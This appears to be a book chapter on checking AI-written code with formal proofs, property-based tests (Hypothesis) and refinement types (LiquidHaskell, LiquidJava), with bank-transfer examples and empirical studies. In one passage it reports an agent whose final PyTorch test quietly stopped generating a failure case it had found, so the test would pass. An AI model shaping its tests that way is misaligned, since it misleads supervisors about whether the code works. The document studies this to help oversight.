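Before agents could write proofs, proving code correct took an enormous amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The proofs for CompCert, a compiler for C, are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Both projects used proof assistants, in which people write much of the proof themselves.

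Verifiers based on SMT solvers automate more of the work but still require a lot of human effort. Ma and colleagues cite a project that took five calendar months to verify a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Mugnier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the proof needed up to ten lines for each line of code.

Companies have therefore mostly proved code whose failure would be expensive. Of the 29 practitioners in the analysis by Brugger and colleagues, 22 named the importance of the software as a main reason to verify it. Mugnier's participants had worked on cryptography, storage, authorization and blockchain software, among other things. Two of them used Dafny to write cryptographic code once and translate it into Java, C#, Go and Rust, so they didn't have to maintain four separate versions. Others proved only a model of the system and tested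 the production code against it, as a later section illustrates with Amazon's Cedar.

Industrial users don't rely on proofs alone. One participant's team ran its verified code in parallel with the existing system, on real requests, before switching to the new code. The team had already tested the code on large numbers of random inputs, but over several months of running both, it still found seven or eight differences between the systems. The proof could not have revealed them, because it showed only that the new code met its specification, not that it matched the old system.

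The benefit of this effort comes later, when the code changes. Several participants said that verification let them make optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky, because a failed proof would expose a mistake.

### Agents that write the proofs

Language models have become much better at writing the assertions and loop invariants that a proof needs, which used to be the most laborious part of verification. DafnyBench measures this with 782 Dafny programs that have had those annotations removed. The model has to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. In Loughridge's *DafnyBench* paper, the best model of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation scored 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later test. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with AxDafny,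 a system that returns the verifier's error messages to the model so it can try again.

Writing the code as well as the proof is harder. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny and gave their system the description and contract for each. With up to 20 attempts per problem, it produced proved code for 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 on its own, with a single attempt per problem, solved 11.6% of the full set. Developers have released stronger models since, so agents can probably do better now.

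Breen and colleagues ran the 127 proved solutions to easy and medium problems on the original competition tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, though none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from translating the Dafny code into Python. But the contracts also set no speed requirements, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easier to prove.

Whole projects are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The best agent completed 27, and ten remained unsolved by any agent, even with ready-made code to work from. The unsolved projects tended to involve conditions that span several parts of a program, such as the consistency of a protocol. Agents often tried to prove these conditions one at a time instead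 of building reusable intermediate results.

The largest effort so far dealt with existing code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. Proving a security property is narrower than proving that a library does its job, but even this would have been infeasible at the cost of proofs like seL4's.

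### What is left for the supervisor

If machines write the proofs, perhaps a person only has to read the specification. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. If an AI proves its code correct, he wrote in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, "you can confidently use it without having to even look at it".

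He is right that nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof that a machine has checked. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the model and the specification. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence mostly supports it.

Sometimes the specification is very short. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Someone who has never programmed can understand and agree with that. But the theorem is incomplete as a specification, since a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

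Most software has no single rule like this. The 43 projects in Vero contain 743 functions that the agents have to write and 2,705 specifications, nearly four for each function. Put in English, one specification for a bank ledger requires that creating an account that does not already exist gives it a balance of zero. This is easy to read, but on its own it would allow the function that creates the account to empty all the others. Another specification has to forbid that, and a supervisor has to notice if it is missing.

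Even experts miss errors in such collections. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, and also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the manual review had missed. The method cannot detect requirements that were left out of the specification.

Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic, proposes to reduce the reading by specifying a whole class of tasks at once. Its *lf-lean* argues that people's work still grows with the number of projects if they write a new specification for each one. Instead, they would write one program that generates the specifications for every task of the same kind, such as translating code from one language to another. This should work well when the tasks share a requirement, but a bank's rules about overdrafts and self-transfers are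 its own, so somebody at the bank still has to state them.

Helper definitions give the supervisor more to read. Suppose the owner of the accounts also wants the contract to require that a transfer never changes the total of all balances. Dafny has no built-in sum over a map, so somebody has to define a function, perhaps called `Total`, and add the postcondition `Total(balance) == old(Total(balance))`. If `Total` mistakenly returned 0 for every input, any code would satisfy this postcondition. The supervisor therefore has to read the definition of `Total`, which is likely to be recursive and is harder to follow than the postcondition.

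Proofs have failed to catch such mistakes in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. One proved component had a transposition error in how it derived cryptographic keys. Another, an encoder for post-quantum cryptography, was correct for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to support. The proofs succeeded because the specifications did not rule these errors out.

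A proof also depends on assumptions about the code and tools it doesn't cover. When Dafny code calls an ordinary library, someone writes a contract for the library, and Dafny assumes the library satisfies it. One of Mugnier's participants knew of a library whose code had changed but whose contract had not. Another had proved a small routine correct, then saw it fail a test because Dafny had translated it incorrectly.

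Preconditions are assumptions too, since ordinary code that calls a proved function may ignore them. If a banking website calls the translated `Transfer` with the same account twice, the proof doesn't cover the result. One participant had a rule that code open to outside callers should have no preconditions. For the transfer, `from != to` would become a condition for accepting the request, so the function itself would have to refuse a self-transfer. It would also have to refuse account names that don't exist.

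## Property-based tests

Property-based testing is a compromise between checking a contract while the program runs and proving that the program satisfies it. A tool looks for faults before anyone relies on the code, without requiring a proof.

The method dates from 2000, when Koen Claessen and John Hughes presented QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Most major languages now have a similar library. The examples below use Hypothesis, the leading one for Python.

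### From property to counterexample

A property is an ordinary function that takes inputs, runs the program on them and asserts something about the outcome. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function `add` and the property that `add(x, y)` equals `add(y, x)`.

A generator produces the inputs. In Hypothesis, `st.integers()` generates whole numbers, and programmers can combine generators to produce more complicated data. The tool calls the property with new random inputs, 100 times by default. An input that makes an assertion fail is a counterexample.

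De Oliveira and colleagues planted a bug in `add` that made it subtract `y` instead of adding it when `x` is greater than 10,000. A random search might first find the bug with `x = 48213` and `y = -977`, from which a reader could learn very little. Hypothesis therefore shrinks the counterexample by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail, until it can't simplify any further. It reported `x = 10001` and `y = 1`. With `x = 10000` the function works, and with `y = 0` adding and subtracting give the same answer. A reader who sees 10,001 can guess, without reading the code, that the function behaves differently above 10,000.

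### The transfer in Hypothesis

The tests below check two properties of the `transfer` function, which returns true if it accepts the request. Each test sets up a bank with three accounts.

```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

# generators
names    = st.sampled_from(["Ana", "Ben", "Cleo"])
money    = st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=1000)
balances = st.fixed_dictionaries(
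               {"Ana": money, "Ben": money, "Cleo": money})
amounts  = st.integers(min_value=-1000, max_value=1000)

# properties
@given(balances, names, names, amounts)
def test_total_is_unchanged(start, payer, receiver, amount):
    assume(payer != receiver)
    bank = Bank(start.copy())
    bank.transfer(payer, receiver, amount)
    assert sum(bank.balance.values()) == sum(start.values())

@given(balances, names, names, amounts)
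def test_receiver_gains_exactly_the_amount(start, payer, receiver, amount):
    assume(payer != receiver)
    bank = Bank(start.copy())
    if bank.transfer(payer, receiver, amount):
        assert bank.balance[receiver] == start[receiver] + amount
```

The `@given` line connects a property to its generators, and `assume` discards draws where somebody pays themselves. A domain expert who programs a little could probably read the two `assert` lines and agree with them.

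Neither property covers the first requirement. Code that accepts a transfer of 130 from an account holding 100 passes both, because the total stays the same and the receiver gains exactly 130, even though the payer ends at −30. A function that refuses every request also passes. Another property, that `transfer` returns true exactly when `0 < amount <= start[payer]`, catches both faults.

The two properties only partly cover the second and third requirements. If Ana pays Ben 30 and the code takes the money from Cleo, both properties still hold. The first property catches code that opens a new account with 1,000 in it, which the Python contract missed. The tests cannot check the fourth requirement because each test performs one transfer at a time.

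Without the `assume` lines, the tool would also try transfers from an account to itself. Code that reads both balances before writing either would then fail the first property, and Hypothesis should shrink the failure to something like this:

```
start    = {"Ana": 1, "Ben": 0, "Cleo": 0}
payer    = "Ana"
receiver = "Ana"
amount   = 1
```

Ana has 1, pays herself 1 and ends up with 2. Someone who has never programmed can see that this is wrong.

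### What 100 runs can miss

Suppose a bug affects one input in 1,000. A single random run misses it with probability 0.999, so 100 independent runs all miss it with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. That gives the test roughly a 10% chance of finding the bug. About 3,000 runs would raise the chance to 95%, and would take almost no time for a function as quick as a transfer. The tool also draws new inputs each time somebody runs the tests, so the chance of finding the bug grows over weeks of use.

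This calculation assumes that the tool is equally likely to draw any input. Hypothesis favours boundary values such as 0, where bugs are common, so it often does better than this. But a generator can also make a bug impossible to find. The one above stops at 1,000, so no number of runs will expose the fault imagined in the contracts section, where code mishandles amounts above 10,000. It also wastes runs, because with uniform draws only about a quarter of the requests would be valid transfers, and the second property checks nothing about the rest.

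Measurements suggest that the bugs these tests find tend to turn up early. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) planted small faults, called mutations, in 40 projects that use Hypothesis. Of the mutations that property-based tests caught, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. On average, one property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutations as one unit test. The comparison slightly favors property-based tests, because each one runs many times and usually takes more work to write, but the gap is large.

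Surprisingly, some of the simplest properties did best. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained some item were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4's postconditions, however, type checks were the weakest kind. The simple tests may have done well here because many mutations make a program crash, which any test that runs the code on varied inputs will detect. A logic mistake in an agent's code may not cause a crash.

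Some programmers run their tests on far fewer than 100 inputs. De Oliveira and colleagues sampled 367 property-based tests from public Python projects. Of these tests, 57 set their own number of runs. The most common choice was 10, which gives a 1% chance of catching the one-in-1,000 bug.

### Kinds of property

Many properties follow one of a few patterns. De Oliveira and colleagues sorted their 367 tests by pattern, and the table gives the shares for six patterns, with examples from a bank.

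| Kind of property | Example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted version | The new code leaves the same balances as the old system | 30% |
| Invariant | A transfer does not change the total of all balances | 17% |
| Hard to compute, easy to check | A proposed set of payments really does settle everyone's debts | 16% |
| Round trip | Exporting an account's history and importing it again gives the same history | 14% |
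| Two routes, one result | Paying 10 and then 20 leaves the same balances as paying 20 and then 10 | 7% |
| Idempotence (repeating an operation changes nothing) | Submitting a payment twice under one reference number moves the money once | 0% |

Most of the remaining tests checked that the program raised the right error, stayed within some bounds or simply didn't crash.

Knowing the patterns helps a supervisor think of properties, but each property still needs checking. For example, payments of 10 and 20 do not always leave the same balance in either order. If an account holds 25 and the 10 is paid first, the account can't cover the 20 and ends at 15. If the 20 is paid first, it ends at 5. The property does hold when the account can cover both payments.

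Comparison is also the most popular pattern in industry. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports that comparison came up in 17 of 30 interviews with users of property-based testing at the trading firm Jane Street. The pattern suits a supervisor whose agent is rewriting an existing program, because the old version already defines most of what the new one should do. For a new program, somebody has to write the trusted version. A trusted transfer would copy the starting balances, subtract the amount from one, add it to the other and compare the result with every balance in the bank. It would completely cover the second and third requirements for the inputs the tool tries, but it is nearly as long as the function itself.

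Some requirements fit none of these patterns. One Jane Street developer described a server whose "nuanced behavior" did not follow any logical law. Another could tell at a glance whether the output of an ordinary test was acceptable, but found it very hard to turn that judgment into a property. Rules with many special cases are also hard to express as properties. If a bank charges different fees by country, customer and day of the week, the only complete property is one that restates the entire fee schedule.

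*PBT-Bench*, by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), measures how well AI agents write property-based tests and defines which bugs such tests can reasonably find. A bug must break a documented rule and appear every time on the same inputs, and a generator must be able to trigger it without files, network connections or clocks. These criteria exclude faults in how a screen looks and many faults that depend on a database. They also exclude the fault in the two simultaneous transfers of 80, which depends on timing, so the same inputs can pass on one run and fail on the next.

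### AUTOSAR, Dropbox and everyday use

Property-based testing has been used in industry for longer than its modest popularity might suggest. In a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers, cited by de Oliveira and colleagues, 4% mentioned Hypothesis, compared with 53% for pytest, the most popular testing framework. Pierce (2026) reports in *Properties for the People* that Hypothesis is downloaded over four million times a week. Automated systems account for many downloads of any popular library, however, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people use it.

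Property-based tests can reveal faults in a specification as well as in code. Engineers at the company Quviq turned the 3,000 pages of AUTOSAR, the carmakers' standard for automotive software, into an executable specification and tested software against it with QuickCheck. Pierce reports that they found more than 200 faults, over 100 of which were inconsistencies in the standard itself. Reading the code could not have settled those.

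A QuickCheck specification of Dropbox, the file-synchronisation service, also exposed several new bugs. But Goldstein and colleagues report that long sequences of timed operations were hard to shrink, and that some tests passed or failed depending on timing. Anyone testing simultaneous transfers this way should expect the same problems. Amazon has used property-based tests to compare a storage node with a simpler reference version, as a later section describes.

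### What experienced users say about them

The Jane Street interviews are the most detailed evidence of how people use property-based tests at work. In 10 of the 30 interviews, participants said the tests had found bugs that their other methods had missed. Some used them for code in which mistakes would be costly, such as software that sends information to a stock exchange.

Properties also help people read code, which matters more to a supervisor. In 18 interviews, participants valued them in code review, and 12 mentioned documentation and communication. One developer dreaded reading 10,000 lines of ordinary tests and preferred a property, "which is usually much shorter". Another pointed out that a comment can go out of date without anyone noticing, whereas the tool rechecks a property whenever the code changes. Some participants, however, found ordinary tests easier to review because they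 show concretely what the code does.

Writing properties was harder. In 16 interviews, participants said it slowed them down, and one thought the most common failure was "not knowing what properties to test". Most of them used property-based tests only where a good property was obvious, and seldom went out of their way to write a subtle one. That works for programmers who choose their own methods, but a supervisor can't always do the same, because the rule that matters most may not have an obvious property.

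The method had worked for the people interviewed. Among those who gave their background, the median participant had seven years of professional experience and six with property-based testing. The researchers asked for sceptics and found only two. They also acknowledge that they study property-based testing and have an interest in the outcome. The interviews show what a skilled team can get from properties, but they contain almost nothing about beginners.

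### The trouble with generators

Even these experienced developers disliked writing generators. In 17 interviews, participants needed inputs that satisfied some condition, such as valid postal addresses or well-formed documents, which purely random data almost never does. One called writing such generators "the biggest annoyance" of using QuickCheck. Many participants relied on Jane Street's tools to derive simple generators from a program's data types, but a type rarely captures a complicated condition.

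Python programmers have similar trouble. De Oliveira and colleagues classified 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming help site Stack Overflow, and 37% concerned generating data. One person asked how to generate postal codes, phone numbers and email addresses. The tests are usually short, with a median of 14 lines in the sample of 367, so writing the assertion may be the smaller part of the work.

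Hypothesis includes a tool, Ghostwriter, that writes tests from templates, without a language model. De Oliveira and colleagues compared its templates with the 203 tests in their sample that belonged to kinds Ghostwriter supports. Ghostwriter could have fully generated 37 of them, which is 18% of the 203 and 10% of the whole sample. Another 61 would have needed changes, and 105 did not fit the templates.

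An agent can take over much of this labour, but the supervisor then has to judge a generator they didn't write. Programmers often skip this step even for generators they wrote themselves. In 11 of the Jane Street interviews, participants admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Another developer recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case he had in mind. But in seven interviews developers described planting bugs to see whether the tests caught them, and in eight they described looking through a few generated inputs. A supervisor could ask an agent for either check, and looking through inputs requires very little training.

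In *Tyche*, Goldstein, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested whether charts make this judgment easier. Their code editor extension, also called Tyche, shows, for example, how large the generated inputs are and how many the test discarded. In an online study, 40 participants ranked sets of inputs by how many bugs each would probably expose. Each of four programs had three sets: a good one, a plausible but flawed one, and a poor one like those an automatic tool might produce. The researchers had already determined the correct order by planting bugs and measuring how quickly each set exposed them.

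Participants used Tyche for two of the programs and a list of inputs with Hypothesis's usual statistics for the other two. With Tyche, they made significantly fewer mistakes on three of the four programs and took about as long. On the fourth, almost everyone was right with either tool, partly because Hypothesis already warned that fewer than 10% of the inputs in the worst set were usable. Half of the participants were beginners at property-based testing, which makes the study more relevant to supervisors than the Jane Street interviews, but nearly all were proficient in Python and most were students. Their confidence had no significant relationship with whether they were right, so a supervisor's feeling that a test is thorough is weak evidence that it is.

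Showing people more of what a test does may also help them find bugs. *TerzoN* (2025) describes a testing tool that combines several kinds of check and shows the result of each. In a randomised trial with 14 professional software engineers, those using it exposed 72% more bugs than those using fast-check, a popular property-based testing tool, and accurately described more than twice as many.

### A language between people and agents

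Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on both the Jane Street study and Tyche, argued in a February 2026 talk that properties suit communication between people and coding agents. People now mostly instruct agents in ordinary language. Pierce thinks imprecise instructions limit what a person can express and make it hard to improve a program step by step. Properties are precise, and a machine can run them.

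The case for property-based tests is persuasive for programmers, because they can write properties in the same language as the program and have no new notation to learn. When a property fails, the tool returns a concrete case instead of a message from a solver. Pierce concedes that writing properties can be hard, because it demands abstract thinking and doesn't suit every situation. His group is experimenting with teaching properties in an introductory programming course. The talk doesn't show that people who don't program could write a property, or read one without help.

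Language models can translate an informal requirement into an executable test, as the coding tool Kiro does. Pierce does not want AI tools "writing specifications all by themselves", but several recent studies let agents do almost exactly that.

### Agents that write the properties

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 tested 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the program or the test was wrong, then either wrote a bug report or revised the test. It was instructed to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code.

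The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged that 56% were real bugs, but only 32% were bugs they would have reported to the developers. They drew the 50 from the four fifths of reports that a language model ranked highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 is probably lower. Ranking did help, since 18 of the 21 reports with a perfect score under a stricter rubric were real bugs. The method was cheap, at about $10 per real bug with the false alarms included.

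One of the real bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library that many other Python programs depend on. A function that should never return a negative number sometimes did, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix. A less clear-cut case was a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested the property that Easter falls on a Sunday, and it failed for some years under the Julian calendar. The developers replied that the behaviour was intended because the calendar systems differ, although they admitted it was confusing. Most people would have agreed with the agent's property. An agent can't tell from the code alone whether odd behaviour is a mistake or intended. Maaz and colleagues call this problem intent ambiguity, and it is another example of the intent gap.

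In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases and compilers. They examined 30 of the distinct failures that its tests produced, and 9 were real faults. The other 21 were false alarms, mostly because the tests expected something the program had never promised. A rival tool that never ran its own tests had 4 real faults in 30. With samples this small, the agent's true rate of real faults could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

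The researchers' bug reports were much more reliable than the raw failures because they had been filtered. Another AI agent discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers reported a remaining candidate only after reading it themselves and reproducing it on a current version of the program. Of 180 reports, the programs' developers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet settled 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. A supervisor who gets the raw failures would have to do this filtering or trust an agent to do it.

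Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs made a program crash or hang. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it states in some way what the right result is. For example, the agent tested cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. A job set for every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, should skip Monday, but one of cronie's tools also listed it for midnight on Monday. To work out the right answer, the agent had written a 92-line model of the rules in cronie's manual. Someone could check the counterexample against the manual in a minute or two, but checking the model would take much longer. This kind of property also lacks the brevity that the Jane Street developers liked.

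Missed bugs are harder to notice than false alarms. To measure how many bugs agents miss, Jing and colleagues planted 365 of them in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that the libraries' own tests did not catch. An agent could read the documentation but received no description of the bugs. It got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed on the faulty library and passed once that bug was removed. When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%.

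The instructions made a large difference to some models. When asked only for a test that exposed uncovered behaviour, Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after the first. Nearly all of its improvement to 81% came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. A couple of other models did slightly worse with the more detailed instructions. Still, a supervisor should probably ask for a test of every documented rule, not just "some tests".

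When property-based tests missed a bug, the cause was often the input generator. In a sample of such failures, 31% came from tests that used `assume` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range was too narrow. The tests for the transfer above could miss bugs in both ways, because they discard self-transfers and never try an amount above 1,000.

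An agent can even introduce such a gap after finding a bug. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent found that a PyTorch function failed when it had no dimensions to rearrange. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated that case, so anyone who later ran only the test would have seen it pass. A supervisor therefore needs the agent's list of failures and excluded inputs as well as the finished tests.

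These agents also had documentation that a supervisor's agent may lack. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78% of the properties were stated in the documentation, and the programs were mature, with manuals that people had written and corrected over many years. For a new transfer function, the only documentation may be the user's short request, which doesn't mention self-transfers, so the agent may have to guess what the property should be.

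## Refinement types

A refinement type puts a condition next to the data it governs, and the compiler or an add-on to it checks the condition on every build. A property-based test, by contrast, is a separate function that somebody has to run. If a programmer declares `amount` to be an integer, an ordinary compiler rejects a call that passes text. With the added condition `amount > 0`, the refinement check also rejects −30. As with a Dafny proof, a successful check covers every input.

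Most of the research concerns liquid types, a family of refinement types that dates from 2008 and limits the conditions to ones an SMT solver can check automatically. The most mature implementation is LiquidHaskell, an add-on for Haskell. LiquidJava is a newer implementation for Java.

### From a type to a formula

To introduce LiquidHaskell, Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025), in *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, use a function that returns the absolute value of a number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5:

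```haskell
{-@ type Nat = {v: Int | v >= 0} @-}
{-@ abs :: Int -> Nat @-}
abs :: Int -> Int
abs n = if n > 0 then n else (-n)
```

Haskell treats the first two lines as comments, but LiquidHaskell reads them. The first defines `Nat` as the integers that are zero or more, with `v` standing for the value. The second requires `abs` to take any integer and return a `Nat`. The rest is ordinary Haskell.

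The function has two branches and each must return a `Nat`, so LiquidHaskell produces a formula for each:

```
then branch:   n > 0         implies    n >= 0
else branch:   not (n > 0)   implies   -n >= 0
```

Both formulas must hold for every integer n. The first is obvious. In the second, n is zero or negative, so −n is zero or positive. The solver looks for an n that breaks either formula and finds none, so the check succeeds. If an edit changed the test in the code to `n > -10`, the first formula would become "n > −10 implies n >= 0". This is false for n = −1, so LiquidHaskell would reject the program.

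The proof covers only what the type requires. A function that returned 0 for every input would pass too, unless the type also required the result to be n or −n. The LiquidJava website, *Extending Java with Liquid Types*, has a similar example, in which the result must be at least 0 and at least n. Code that returned 0 for every negative number would satisfy that. The accompanying text instead describes the condition as a value between 0 and n, which the correct answer for −5 would violate. A supervisor who relied on such an English summary would be approving a different condition from the one the checker verified.

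The solver's integers also differ from the computer's. *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes that LiquidHaskell treats Haskell's `Int` as an integer of unlimited size. On most machines an `Int` has 64 bits, and its lowest value has no positive counterpart. `abs` returns a negative number for that input, despite the proof that its result is never negative.

### What the logic leaves out

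A logic is decidable if some procedure can settle every statement in it with a yes or a no. Liquid types use only decidable logics so that programmers can see errors in the editor as they type and don't have to supply hints, as they often do in Dafny.

LiquidJava's conditions are written in quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic. "Linear" means a condition can add and compare unknown numbers and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. A post by Fonseca, also titled *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, gives the example that `x*2` is fine but `x*y` may not be. So a rule that a fee equals the amount times the customer's rate is a problem if both can vary. "Quantifier-free" rules out statements about every member of a collection, such as every other account in a bank.

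The boundary is blurred in practice. Tools let programmers write conditions outside the decidable logic because the solver can sometimes simplify them. For example, if b is always 2, the condition a × b > 0 becomes a + a > 0. LiquidHaskell also accepts helper functions called measures, such as one that counts the items in a list, and proofs that people write partly by hand. These features let programmers express more rules, but make it hard to predict which ones LiquidHaskell can check. Fonseca counts this uncertainty among the main difficulties for users.

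A refinement type can also miss a rule about the order of events. In *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, Domínguez and Spiwack (2025) applied LiquidHaskell to a part of a compiler that replaces variables with other expressions. This code has to rename a variable whose name is already in use, because otherwise two different variables can become one. They showed a faulty version that skips the renaming and still passes the check. The type restricted which names could appear in the result, but it didn't require the code to compare each new name with the existing ones before adding it. They fixed this by hiding the set of names, so that the only function able to add a name also made the comparison. A bank could hide its balances in the same way and let other code change them only through `transfer`.

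LiquidJava can express a class protocol, a common kind of rule about order that lists the methods a program may call on an object in each state. An example in *LiquidJava* (Gamboa, Fonseca and Aldrich, 2022) describes a file reader that is either open or closed. The checker rejects a program that closes the file and then tries to read from it.

### The transfer with refined types

The transfer is easiest to type as a function that takes two balances and an amount and returns the two new balances. In LiquidHaskell it could look like this:

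```haskell
{-@ transfer :: payer:Nat -> receiver:Nat
             -> amount:{v:Int | 0 < v && v <= payer}
             -> ( {v:Int | v == payer - amount}
                , {v:Int | v == receiver + amount} ) @-}
transfer :: Int -> Int -> Int -> (Int, Int)
transfer payer receiver amount = (payer - amount, receiver + amount)
```

The type of `amount` refers to the payer's balance, so the limit changes from call to call. With balances of 100 and 50, LiquidHaskell accepts a program that transfers 30 and rejects one that tries to transfer 130.

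Usually, though, nobody knows the amount until a customer enters it. The code that receives the request then has to test the amount before it calls `transfer`:

```haskell
{-@ request :: Nat -> Nat -> Int -> (Nat, Nat) @-}
request :: Int -> Int -> Int -> (Int, Int)
request payer receiver amount =
  if 0 < amount && amount <= payer
    then transfer payer receiver amount
    else (payer, receiver)
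```

LiquidHaskell treats the `if` test as true inside the `then` branch, as it did for `abs`. If an agent omits the test, here or in any other code that later calls `transfer`, the check fails. This is a strong way to enforce the first requirement. But the type of `request` requires only that balances never become negative, so a version that refused every request or set both balances to zero would pass. To rule out both versions, somebody has to give `request` a stricter type.

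The second requirement appears almost word for word in the result type, although the type is now longer than the code.

The types cover only part of the third requirement. An ordinary Haskell function that receives three numbers and returns two cannot change anything else. But other code has to store the results, and it could write them to the wrong accounts. A type for that code would need the phrase "every other account", which quantifier-free logic does not allow. One workaround is to treat all the balances as a single map and require the new map to equal the old one with two entries replaced. Domínguez and Spiwack built a prototype that lets LiquidHaskell's solver handle maps, but they used it for their compiler example, not for anything like a bank.

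Refinement types cannot express the fourth requirement at all. In the example of the two simultaneous transfers of 80, each call satisfies its type, and the extra money appears only when the program stores the results.

The refinement types also allow a self-transfer. `transfer 100 100 30` returns 70 and 130, and if both balances came from one account, its new balance is whichever result the program stores last. In the Dafny version, the verifier could not prove the contract until a precondition excluded self-transfers, and that failure revealed the gap in the requirements. Here the type checker reports no error, because the function receives balances and not account names.

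### Short annotations in Java

The best evidence that untrained programmers can use refinement types comes from LiquidJava. Its designers first showed several notations to 50 people who knew Java. More of them liked having a separate annotation beside each parameter than liked having a single annotation for the whole method, and far fewer found the separate annotations unacceptable, so LiquidJava uses them.

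*User-driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java* (Gamboa, Santos and colleagues, 2021 preprint; conference version 2023) reports a test of its refinement types for Java with 30 Java developers. Four fifths of them were at best vaguely familiar with refinement types. Before receiving any explanation, they read annotations in a program and had to write one correct and one incorrect use of each, for instance by assigning a variable one value that its condition allowed and one that it did not. Of the participants, 87% succeeded with variables and 97% with methods, but only 47% succeeded with class protocols, and about a quarter left that question blank.

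The high scores are easy to believe because a condition such as `r >= 0 && r <= 255` is ordinary Java. A class protocol, by contrast, uses new keywords and requires the reader to follow an object through several states.

The participants then watched a four-minute video and annotated programs themselves. All got the variables and the class protocol right, so the protocols were apparently more unfamiliar than difficult. For methods, 80% were completely correct, but only 43% were for the fields of a class. Even so, every participant rated the work 4 or 5 out of 5 for ease.

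Gamboa and colleagues marked answers as "compiler correct" if they made LiquidJava behave as expected but were not completely right. Such answers are a hazard for a supervisor because the checker does not flag them. The 2022 poster by Gamboa and colleagues also reports that partial refinements "might mislead developers".

The participants also looked for bugs in two programs, using plain Java for one and LiquidJava for the other. One program called the methods of `Socket`, a Java class for network connections, in the wrong order. All 15 people who had LiquidJava found the mistake, compared with 1 of the 15 who had plain Java, but at least 7 of those with LiquidJava did not completely fix it. The other program misused `ArrayDeque`, a class for storing items in order. Everyone found and fixed that bug, but they were faster with LiquidJava. The researchers suggest that refinements help most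 with classes a programmer doesn't know well, which would include much of what an agent writes.

In the bug-finding tasks, each class already had correct rules, so participants benefited from a specification they had not written. A supervisor would be in the same position only if someone had made sure the specification was correct.

All 30 participants said they would use LiquidJava in their projects, but they were answering the people who had just taught it to them, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do at work.

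### Harder conditions in LiquidHaskell

Refinement types look much harder in the 2025 study by Gamboa and colleagues, who observed 12 Haskell programmers new to LiquidHaskell and interviewed seven people who had used it in projects. The newcomers were seven professional developers, four undergraduates and a faculty member with a doctorate in theorem proving. Each had a session of up to two hours to follow a tutorial and then work on a queue made of two lists.

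The researchers identified nine barriers. An agent could remove several of them for a supervisor, including the difficult installation, the scarce documentation and the lack of help from the code editor. It could also handle small notation mistakes. For example, six newcomers typed round brackets where LiquidHaskell needs curly ones, and the error message pointed them to a minus sign instead. The agent could also wait for slow checks, one of which took about five hours.

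Other barriers would remain. In pilot sessions, one exercise required participants to work out a complicated invariant themselves and took more than 30 minutes. The researchers dropped it and supplied the properties in English. One participant said that turning the properties into types was not especially hard, but finding them would have been.

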